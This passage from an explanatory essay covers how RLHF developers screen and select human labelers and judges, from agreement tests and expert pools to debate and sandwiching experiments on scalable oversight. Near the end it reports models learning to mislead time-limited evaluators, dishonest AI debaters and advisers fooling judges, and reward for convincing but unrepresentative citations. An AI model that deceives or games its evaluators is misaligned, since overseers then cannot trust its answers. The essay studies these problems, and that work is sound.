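The same formula gives the chances of passing a test like Meta's third one, with 27 matches out of 31:

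| Long-run agreement with researchers | Chance of passing with 38 of 50 | Chance of passing with 27 of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 81% |
| 80% | 81% | 23% |
| 70% | 22% | 2% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on summaries 73% of the time. Someone who agreed with Meta's team at that rate would pass the 31-item test about once in twenty attempts. So Meta either turned away nearly everyone or, more likely, chose questions on which its team had a clear answer.

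With a longer test, fewer people pass or fail by chance. With 200 items and the same 76% pass mark, about 93% of the first group and 4% of the second would pass, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. This is an improvement if the second group is worse at the job, but if its members want different things from a chatbot, the longer test excludes more of their views.

### Careless workers and careful dissenters

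The calculation is the same regardless of why a candidate scores 70%. Some people get that score because they skim, and others read every answer closely but prefer shorter ones or find fewer jokes offensive. A test will mostly screen out careless people if any attentive person would give the researchers' answer, as when one reply ignores the question or misquotes an article. It will also screen out people with different values if the items depend on how much an answer should hedge or whether a remark is judgmental. OpenAI's definition of sensitive text included political and judgmental content, so its first criterion probably screened out some people of each kind.

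A careful candidate might match the researchers on 95% of clear-cut items but only 40% of contested ones, while a careless candidate matches them on 70% of both. On a 50-item test with 45 clear-cut items and 5 contested ones, the careful candidate can expect about 45 matches and the careless one 35. If the test has 25 items of each kind, the careful candidate can expect about 34 matches and the careless one still 35. A developer who uses the second test will usually reject both, and may rate the careless candidate slightly higher.

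The total score doesn't show which kind of candidate produced it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a similar problem in a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, each judged by three people. When one person disagreed with the other two, that person may have had a different threshold for offense or may have misread the post. A screening test usually provides even less information, since it compares only one candidate with one answer key.

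A developer can learn more by repeating some items later. If the careless candidate's errors are random, she will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a candidate with settled views will nearly always give the same answer again. Looking at which items a candidate missed, or asking for reasons, also helps. Stiennon and colleagues held video calls to discuss points of disagreement with labelers they had already hired.

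Even a filter for consistency can change the labelers' overall judgment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people who applied their harm judgments more consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than less consistent people. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological differences explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter probably would not exclude a particular social group. But a model trained on the filtered data might well refuse more requests. The higher ratings could be the correct ones, if careless people scatter their ratings around the middle of the scale and lower the average for harmful text. It could also be that people who see harm as a matter of degree give lower and less consistent ratings.

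### Agreement without correctness

Screening by agreement can produce a group that is very consistent but not accurate. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 US workers on Mechanical Turk, all with more than 1,000 approved tasks and approval rates of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities of a good summary, such as faithfulness to the article, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries on each quality, and the researchers graded the answers against their own.

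Of the 200 workers, 62 failed an attention check. Of the rest, only 8 got everything right and another 18 made one mistake, so 26 (13%) qualified for the next stage, rating 40 more summaries in about an hour. Twelve (6%) finished it. The process cost $514, about $43 for each successful worker. At that price, a developer could find 40 labelers for roughly $1,700, which is little compared with the cost of thousands of hours of labeling. The 174 who failed the first stage got $1 each, for work listed at $2 an hour in the researchers' cost table.

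Zhang and colleagues then asked workers to rate how much information pairs of summaries had in common. Eight of the twelve screened workers completed the whole task. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53. Among 276 workers who had passed only the platform's filters, it was 0.08. Eight workers recruited through CloudResearch agreed about as much as the screened group, at 0.51.

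The results for correctness were much less encouraging. The researchers compared a sample of 50 ratings with the median judgment of a group of experts. The screened workers' correlation with the experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether they were good or bad at the task. The CloudResearch workers' correlation with the experts was 0.08, although their ratings correlated significantly with those of the screened workers. Perhaps both groups of workers understood the task in the same way and the experts understood it differently. The language model GPT-4's correlation with the experts was 0.83.

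Zhang and colleagues also tried removing unreliable workers after the task, using a statistical method that estimates each person's competence from everyone's answers. As they raised the competence threshold, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.75, but at the highest threshold only 7.6% of the workers were left and 12 of the 30 tasks had no ratings. Almost any dataset will show high agreement if the developer discards enough of the people who disagree, so the developer still needs to check some judgments against known answers.

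### Whether stricter filtering improves the reward model

Developers have not settled on how strictly to screen labelers for agreement. Anthropic's early assistant project did not screen for it. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Menick and colleagues, who trained DeepMind's GopherCite model, used a "super group" of labelers who had agreed closely with experts. These projects differ in too many other ways to show which policy is better.

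The most direct evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who found that filtering their data after collection generally hurt the reward model's accuracy. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others but still worth including, and excluding workers with lower agreement rates "did not help". This makes sense if the errors were mostly random. A labeler who agrees with researchers 65% of the time still does better than chance, and over thousands of comparisons her random mistakes largely cancel out. But all of these labelers had already passed the initial threshold, and the researchers had fired the lowest performers, so the finding does not show that a developer can do without screening.

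Higher accuracy after screening labelers may not mean that a model has improved. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict how individual people will judge a text. The models were more accurate for people who tended to agree with others, while the number of labels a person had supplied made no statistically significant difference. If this also holds for reward models, a developer who drops unusual labelers from both the training and test data will see accuracy rise even if those labelers' judgments were sound, because the remaining people are easier to predict. The paper treats the pattern as a bias toward people with popular opinions, but it also suggests that dataset creators who want high performance should work on their guidelines to increase agreement. For a developer trying to serve people with unpopular opinions, following that suggestion could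 make this bias worse.

### Testing the model on unscreened labelers

If developers choose labelers who agree with them, the resulting model may please only people like those labelers. OpenAI checked for this with held-out labelers, whose judgments it did not use to train InstructGPT. These labelers came from the same vendors as the training labelers but had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers.

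The held-out labelers also agreed with each other more often than the screened ones, 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points) compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points), and the margins of error are too small to explain the difference. This may be because the screening test selected for agreement with researchers, which does not guarantee agreement among labelers. Two people who each match the researchers on 80% of two-way choices will match each other on only 68% if their disagreements with the researchers are independent. The held-out labelers may also have judged easier pairs. Either way, these figures give no sign that screening made OpenAI's team unusually uniform.

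In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four, and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept nearly nine-tenths of their advantage over chance when tested on new people. They had learned mostly shared preferences and a few specific to the labelers in their training data.

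These results are good evidence that InstructGPT was not just fitted to the quirks of about 40 individuals, but weak evidence about anyone else. Everyone in the five groups had passed the same screening test, so the second experiment could not measure how well the reward models predict the preferences of people who would have failed it. The held-out labelers had not taken the test, but they had signed up with the same vendors for the same sort of paid work, mostly in English. Neither experiment included people who would never take such a job.

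The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked, and training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. People who disagree about politics, manners and religion can still prefer the same answer when the other one doesn't do what was asked. To find out whether the model had absorbed its labelers' values, OpenAI would have needed to ask people who disagree about those values to compare competent answers that reflect the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

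Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want. To compare WebGPT with the top-voted answers on Reddit, they hired new contractors who had not seen those criteria and gave them only brief instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Labelers using the detailed criteria preferred the model's answers 56% of the time, but they compared the model with OpenAI's own demonstrators instead of Reddit users, so the difference does not show how much the criteria mattered. OpenAI also still told the new contractors to rate accuracy, coherence and usefulness, so they did not choose freely.

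## Degrees and professional expertise

A careful labeler who shares the developer's standards may still be unable to tell whether a proof is valid or a dose is safe. Developers who need such judgments hire people who know the subject, usually by asking for a relevant degree or work experience. Their papers don't always make clear whether they required these qualifications or just found that most of their labelers had them.

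### Degrees required and degrees found

Most of WebGPT's contractors had a degree, which Nakano and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the work. They mention no education requirement, so someone without a degree who did well in the paid trial could presumably have stayed.

DeepMind recruited labelers on a crowd platform for GopherCite, a model that backs its answers with quotations from web pages (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). It accepted only people in the UK who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. It set the same conditions for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). About two-thirds of Sparrow's labelers had an undergraduate degree as their highest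 qualification, 30% had a master's or similar, and 4% had a doctorate. Neither project required a degree in a particular subject. GopherCite's questions ranged from the sun on Uruguay's flag to why touch screens don't work with gloves on, so no one subject would have covered them.

The GopherCite project also shows that graduates often don't judge answers the way researchers do. The researchers gave 100 of these graduates 20 pairs of answers that they had already judged themselves. To pass, a candidate had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on which answer was better, and equally often on whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. Of the 100 candidates, 24 passed. Three more rounds of testing brought the pool to 113 people.

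Some of the other 76 were unlucky, since a candidate who agrees with the researchers on exactly 85% of preferences in the long run would still fall short on a set of 20 about one time in three. But the question of whether a quotation supports a claim usually has a right answer, so many of these graduates were probably poor at the task. DeepMind tested nobody without a degree, and such people might have done worse or just as well.

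DeepMind had Sparrow's labelers practice on 5 to 10 worked examples and discarded the data of those who got fewer than 75% of its check questions right. Even so, when labelers chose the best of three responses, they agreed only 67% of the time, excluding ties (chance would give 33%). Glaese and colleagues write that labelers often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

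For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected written feedback on model answers from separate pools of labelers for general questions, STEM, code, and languages other than English. Labelers in the STEM and code pools needed relevant qualifications, such as an undergraduate degree in a related field or experience as a software engineer. The same team then collected preference comparisons for the same prompts and answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required a relevant degree for STEM and work experience in software engineering for code. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Labelers could search the web but not use language models.

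The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries on HealthBench, a test of how models handle conversations about health. The physicians mainly contributed grading criteria, which is a different use of expertise from choosing between two answers.

### How skill enters the formula

The Bradley-Terry formula takes no account of who is judging. To allow for skill, researchers multiply the difference in scores by a number that belongs to the labeler:

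P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(b · (r(A) − r(B)))

Here b is the labeler's reliability. A labeler with b = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a very high b nearly always picks the answer with the higher score. The table shows how often two labelers, one with b = 0.5 and one with b = 2.2, would pick the better answer:

| Gap between the two scores | b = 0.5 | b = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 85% |
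| 3.0 | 82% | 99.9% |

Experts have the biggest advantage over other raters when the difference in quality between two answers is moderate. When the answers are almost equally good, experts are close to guessing too, and when one is far worse, most people notice. Developers therefore get the most for their money by sending experts the pairs in which only someone who knows the subject can clearly see that one answer is worse.

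A developer cannot avoid the problem by assigning every labeler the same average reliability. If each labeler in the table makes half the judgments, the better answer wins 73% of the time at a gap of 0.8, as it would with a single labeler whose b is 1.2. At a gap of 3, it wins 91% of the time, which matches a single labeler whose b is 0.8. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single labeler of this kind can represent such a mixture.

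Like the original formula, this one doesn't account for labelers who want different things, such as an expert who values brevity more than the public does. And because b is never negative, the formula gives even the worst labeler at least a 50% chance of choosing the better response in every pair, which isn't true of a layperson who is fooled by a convincing error.

### Choosing which labeler to ask

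A labeler can be reliable on questions about heart drugs but unreliable on questions about contract law. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let b depend on the question as well as on the labeler. They created four artificial teachers, each most reliable in one area and less reliable further from it. A program used the teachers' comparisons to learn to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk. When it picked a teacher at random for each comparison, it earned average rewards of 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always picked the most reliable teacher for each comparison, the rewards rose to 756 and 890.

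The gain in walking is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in balancing is less certain, since there were only five runs and their standard deviation was above 330 with either method. The program also had an advantage because it was given each teacher's exact reliability on every question, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be feasible with people. Their early attempts to estimate expertise suggested that this is hard.

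Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise. With language models, this might happen when a user asks how to tax income from a drug patent, and one answer is stronger on tax while the other is stronger on patents. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such comparisons by choosing pairs that resembled each other. This raised the walking reward slightly, to 950, but lowered the balancing reward to 580, possibly because the program learns little from very similar pairs. When they also favored pairs on which the program was uncertain, the rewards were 939 for walking and 794 for balancing.

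*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies how to choose among labelers whose error rates are known in advance. The most reliable labeler is not always the most informative. An almost infallible labeler picks the better answer nearly every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so her choices show only which answer is ahead. The less reliable labeler with b = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time when the gap in quality is 1 and 82% of the time when the gap is 3, so enough of his choices would show how large the gap is.

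Freedman and colleagues also let the program decide whether to ask at all. At each step, it can act on its current estimates or pay for a teacher's opinion. In their simplest example, an apple is worth 8 and a banana 2, but the program starts without this information. It pays an expert once to find out which is better and then collects apples, since a second opinion would cost money without changing its choice. In a simulated task of recommending research papers, programs that chose when to ask and whom to ask did better than programs with a fixed period for questions.

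These problems are tiny compared with training a language model. The researchers deliberately kept the number of possible preferences small enough for exact calculation, and they assumed that all teachers share the same preferences. Still, the fruit example suggests that a developer with a limited budget should pay for an expert's judgment only where it could change the result.

### Many votes or one expert

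A developer who can't afford experts could ask more people and go with the majority. If an odd number of people, n, judge independently and each is right with probability p, then

P(majority right) = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 people is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85%, and a majority of 101 is right 98%. So 25 such people can replace one expert who is right 85% of the time, and they cost less if the expert charges more than 25 times as much per judgment as each of them.

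The crowd is even better value if the developer only wants to train a reward model, because each person can judge a different pair and the developer doesn't need a verdict on any particular pair. Statisticians measure how much a single choice reveals about the gap between two answers as b² · p · (1 − p). At a gap of 0.8, this is about 0.06 and 0.61 for the two labelers in the table, so one judgment from the expert reveals about as much as ten from the other labeler.

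Ten times as many comparisons may not improve a reward model very much. Nakano and colleagues found that each doubling of WebGPT's comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. If that trend continued, ten times the data would add roughly 6 percentage points.

All these calculations assume that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in one pair out of five, the worse answer contains a fluent mistake that fools 90% of laypeople, and that they are right 72.5% of the time on the other pairs. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 25 is now right only 79% of the time. No crowd of any size can do better than 80%, which is below the expert's 85%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the pairs with the fluent mistake.

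The developer would not notice this from the agreement rate, because two laypeople would agree on 82% of the pairs that contain the fluent mistake and only 60% of the others.

Fluent mistakes probably do fool people in this way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how people judged generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertive wording distorted people's judgments about errors, and people also preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that RLHF could make models more assertive. This doesn't prove that experts would resist confident wording, but they can at least check an answer against their own knowledge of the subject.

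Nakano and colleagues also found that their labelers had trouble spotting subtle false statements. They write that checking an answer often takes expertise, even with a search engine. They reduced the problem by having labelers check claims against references. Menick and colleagues had labelers check claims against quotations, and told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct and to use no outside tools.

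Having labelers check answers against cited sources replaces knowledge of the subject with careful reading, which is far cheaper to hire. The checks are only as reliable as the sources. WebGPT once answered, with a reference, that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their method rewards a model for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even when these don't fairly represent the evidence. A specialist in the subject might know what evidence the model had left out.

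### Reward models trained on each kind of labeler

Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each annotator pool's data in HelpSteer3-Preference, and tested all of them on two collections of correct and incorrect answers. Each pool judged different prompts, so the comparison is less clean than if experts and generalists had judged the same pairs of answers. Random guessing would score 50% on every test, and in the "hard" part of RM-Bench the incorrect answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one.

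| Pool whose judgments trained the model | Comparisons in the pool's data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| STEM (relevant degree) | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code (software engineers) | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

The STEM pool's data produced about as good a reward model as the general pool's, with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Scientists' judgments may contain more information, or training on scientific prompts may prepare a reward model better for these two tests, which include a lot of mathematics and reasoning.

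The engineers' results are odder. The model trained on their judgments did worst of the three on JudgeBench's coding questions, although that part of the test seems to have only a few dozen items, because scores move in steps of about 2.4 points. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the model did little better than chance.

Wang and colleagues blame the labeling instructions. They had told the engineers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a good style, while both tests measure only whether the code is correct. This explanation is plausible, because the same model had the best score on RM-Bench's easy part, where the correct answer is also the longer or better formatted one. The engineers may have been excellent judges of what NVIDIA asked them to judge. If so, a developer can lose much of the benefit of hiring experts by asking them to judge qualities other than the ones it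 needs.

Including specialists didn't eliminate the bias toward long answers either. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the general, STEM and code data together, of which specialists had supplied about 42%. The model picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. The specialists may have favored long answers as much as the other labelers did, or the other labelers' preferences may have outweighed theirs.

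The team used human specialists partly because it knew of no evidence on how well a language model playing a specialist would do the job. It also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting specialists, directly or through vendors, even though these companies had the strongest models. This recruitment is reasonable evidence that expert judgments were still worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much they improved the models.

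The shift toward specialists makes sense because, as models improve, most of the output that software can't check is either a matter of taste or too difficult for a layperson to judge.

### Experts who write the criteria

Choosing the better of two answers with a click records very little of what an expert knows. It doesn't show which line of code was wrong or why a dose was dangerous. Wang and colleagues therefore had three to five people write 2 to 10 sentences about each answer in the feedback dataset. Feedback on code was the longest, averaging 519 characters, compared with 438 for general questions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because labelers who check code can point to specific faults.

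Other people then edited the answers according to the feedback. Early in the project, editors often changed what they thought needed changing instead. The researchers had these tasks redone and kept the earlier edits as examples of what a model should not do. Some of the rejected changes may have been improvements, but the project needed editors who would follow the feedback even when they disagreed with it.

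WebGPT's training used only the labelers' final verdicts. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the labelers' more detailed ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate.

HealthBench's physicians wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer to a particular conversation. In the usual form, each criterion is worth some points, and someone else, or a language model, checks which ones an answer meets. The score is then

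score = points earned / points available

A user might write that his chest feels tight and his left arm is numb. A physician might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance at once, 5 for plain language, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for not presenting a diagnosis as certain. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 10 out of 20. A clumsy answer that meets only the ambulance criterion also scores 10, and it would rank below the first if the checker deducted a point for confusing wording.

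Averages over many conversations can hide such failures too. The survey of medical models reports that performance on HealthBench dropped by a third in the worst case, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A developer who uses rubric scores as a training reward would probably want failure on some criteria to override the rest of the score.

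A major advantage of rubrics is that developers can reuse them to grade every answer that any model gives to the same prompt, whereas a comparison covers only two answers. If a physician charges $100 to write a rubric and the developer applies it to 1,000 answers, her work costs 10 cents per answer, plus the cost of checking each answer against the rubric.

DeepMind had divided the work in a similar way for Sparrow. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice, and ordinary labelers then decided whether a conversation broke them. Labelers don't need legal training to see that a chatbot has given specific legal advice instead of suggesting a lawyer. But they agreed poorly on subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions, so an expert's criterion helps only if other people can apply it. A rubric can also be incomplete. If the physician left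 out a dangerous drug interaction, the checker wouldn't test for it and the reward wouldn't reflect it.

### Cost, narrowness and disagreement

Experts are expensive even in modest numbers. If three labelers judged each of the 4,918 STEM comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, and each took 10 minutes per comparison, as in WebGPT, the work would take about 2,460 hours. Hiring specialists who charge $80 an hour more than generalists would then add about $197,000. That could be worth paying for feedback on medical advice but not on birthday poems.

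An education requirement also excludes everyone who didn't go to university, even from judgments that a degree doesn't help with. DeepMind required Sparrow's labelers to have a degree even when they were deciding whether a reply was insulting or relied on a stereotype. Similarly, a physician knows which dose is dangerous but has no special expertise in how blunt the warning should be. If she gives one overall preference, the reward model learns her taste along with her knowledge. A developer could ask her only about the facts and have a broader group judge the tone, but it would then have to decide how to combine their judgments.

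Experts also disagree, and developers don't always keep a record of it. For each comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments closest to each other and dropped the comparison if those three were still too far apart. If four engineers prefer one program and the fifth notices a security hole in it, this rule deletes the fifth engineer's judgment. The team had found that outliers in early feedback tended to be mistaken, so the rule probably removes more errors than insights. After filtering, agreement was almost the same in the STEM pool (a weighted kappa of 0.894) as in the general pool (0.896). Because the filter removes most disagreement from both pools, we can't tell from these figures whether scientists agree more than other people.

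Developers can check a degree more easily than judgment, which probably explains why degree requirements are so common. But on a crowd platform the degree may be self-reported, and a genuine degree can be in the wrong specialty. Questions with known answers, in the same subject as the real work, would test the skill directly and let in people who learned the subject without a degree.

No test will find a labeler who knows about everything a model is asked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a check by two in-house labelers, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics. They marked some examples as "unfamiliar" and said they could not guarantee that the revised answers contained no new mistakes. HelpSteer3-Preference's rating scale let labelers reject both answers as invalid but had no option for "I don't know", so a labeler who couldn't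 judge the answers had to guess or skip the task.

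## Judges chosen because they are not experts

Hiring experts only helps while some person still knows more about the question than the model does. Researchers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that outperform their supervisors, study what people could do after that point. They choose judges who can't work out the answer alone, because a judge who could wouldn't need to rely on a better-informed adviser. The adviser is a person or model that may be wrong or lying, and the researchers compare the judges' verdicts with an answer they already know.

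### Who should judge a debate

Much of this work tests debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge may reach an answer she couldn't have found herself. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that this depends on the judge, because they expect debate to amplify her good reasoning or her biases. Honest debaters will win if she can follow arguments she wouldn't have thought of and changes her mind when someone exposes a bias. But if she welcomes bad evidence for what she already believes, debaters will learn to supply it. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They call this an intuition, and they did not know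 which side of the threshold most people fall on.

Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges". They based the idea on Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, kept their advantage for years and did even better in teams. Brief training also improved ordinary forecasters. To identify good judges, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time to think, or of known experts. They warn that any such filter could bias the choice of judges, and that knowing a subject may be quite different from judging arguments about it well.

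Researchers also ask whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another. Developers can test judges only on questions with known answers, but they need judges for questions whose answers aren't known. If the skill doesn't carry over, a high test score is weak evidence that someone will judge those questions well.

In an informal trial at OpenAI, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson, who sided with the dishonest one. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. Two debates are little evidence, but the first shows that a lay judge can pick the wrong side for reasons unrelated to the strength of the arguments.

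### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the usual design for these experiments, which is to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as it would with the experts' feedback. For example, researchers could train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both, then try to match the result using people who barely know one of the languages. The experts must take no part in the second attempt, because the aim is to learn how to manage without them.

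A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that this would be easy. The commenter argued that business owners who know no contract law have hired lawyers for centuries, yet owners who do know it still usually end up with much better contracts.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Their non-experts could chat with an Anthropic assistant model as much as they liked before answering multiple-choice questions. Surge AI supplied ten participants and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Five answered exam questions from a test called MMLU, many of which need specialized knowledge. The other five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, from a collection called QuALITY, with five minutes per question.

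| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These figures leave out two of the ten participants. Working alone, one answered 84% of the exam questions correctly and the other 89% of the story questions, both better than the model. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Including them would have raised the averages for people working alone only to about 63% and 57%, still below the model's best results. Such skills would be useful in an ordinary labeling project, but they make people unsuitable for this kind of experiment. Researchers therefore have to test whether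 people hired without a qualification are non-experts.

The participants who remained did much better with the model, but they sometimes trusted it too much. On exam questions where their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right 81% of the time. They saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if they were supervising a model on questions that people can't answer.

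### Two debate experiments

The first attempts to help human judges with debate failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to a question about a text they had not read. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. In both studies, people did about as well without the arguments.

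In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. On average, the quotations revealed 3.5% of the text. The debate continued until the judge chose to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer.

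Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of studying Jewish legal reasoning. The university paid them by the hour regardless of results, but a leaderboard ranked judges by their average score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times she extended the debate. A judge who says 50% at once scores −1. One who extends the debate twice and ends 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, but if she is 90% sure of the wrong one, she scores about −3.4. The formula therefore rewards honest doubt and discourages judges from continuing until they have seen most of the story.

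Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with a single adviser (p = 0.04). Dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 acted as the debaters and the adviser, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser, so debate gave no detectable advantage. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, and judges were right more often in those cases than when it argued for the right one.

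In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges heard only from AI debaters. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a platform that finds labelers by referral, trained them and kept 21. They chose these judges for their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations. They ignored accuracy because a developer supervising a superhuman model wouldn't know which answers were right. This makes the selection realistic, but judges can also agree because they share a mistake.

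The judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Earlier research found that people who can read the whole text get about 89% of these questions right, though Khan and colleagues expect the figure to be higher for their selection of questions. Debate therefore closed most of the gap between guessing and reading the story.

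The comparison with a single adviser is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted it would score 50%, but the same judge would score 90% with an ordinary assistant that is right 90% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a review of these experiments, notes that judges agree with a stronger adviser more often and become less accurate, which makes this baseline easier to beat as models improve. A tougher comparison is to show the judge a separate case for each answer, without any exchange between the two sides.

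### How far these judges resemble real overseers

Competitive debaters have practice in noticing evasions, and people who take turns as the liar learn how to mislead a judge. Khan and colleagues' judges lacked that background, but nearly a third of the recruits did not make the final group. Neither experiment shows how well a randomly chosen person, or a labeler who skims to earn more per hour, would judge.

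Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment seem to have differed in skill. Each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates between them. If every judge had been 84% accurate, two judges picked in advance would have a perfect record about once in 500 tries. But these two were picked afterwards because they did best, which makes luck a much more likely explanation, so their record is only weak evidence that exceptionally accurate "superjudges" exist.

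The causes of judges' mistakes are more useful for hiring. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they got wrong, and stopped after one round in 25%. More patient judges would have avoided some of these mistakes, and requiring a second round might have helped too. A degree in the subject probably wouldn't have helped much, because the debates were about fictional stories.

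A more serious problem is that the judges lacked only access to the text. Given the story and half an hour, most of them could probably have answered the questions themselves. But someone who doesn't know enough mathematics can read a whole proof without recognizing the false step, even when it is quoted to her. Both teams acknowledge that future models may have advantages over people besides access to information, such as better reasoning or persuasion. Their results therefore best support using debate when the judge can understand the decisive evidence once someone points it out.

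Capable people can also judge poorly when they have too little time. The evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) were 35 native English speakers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Training models on stand-ins for human approval made these time-limited evaluators approve more wrong answers, while the models barely improved at the tasks. Many developers would accept such people as qualified labelers, so a suitable background is not enough when labelers have only a few minutes.

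### Harder questions and stronger models

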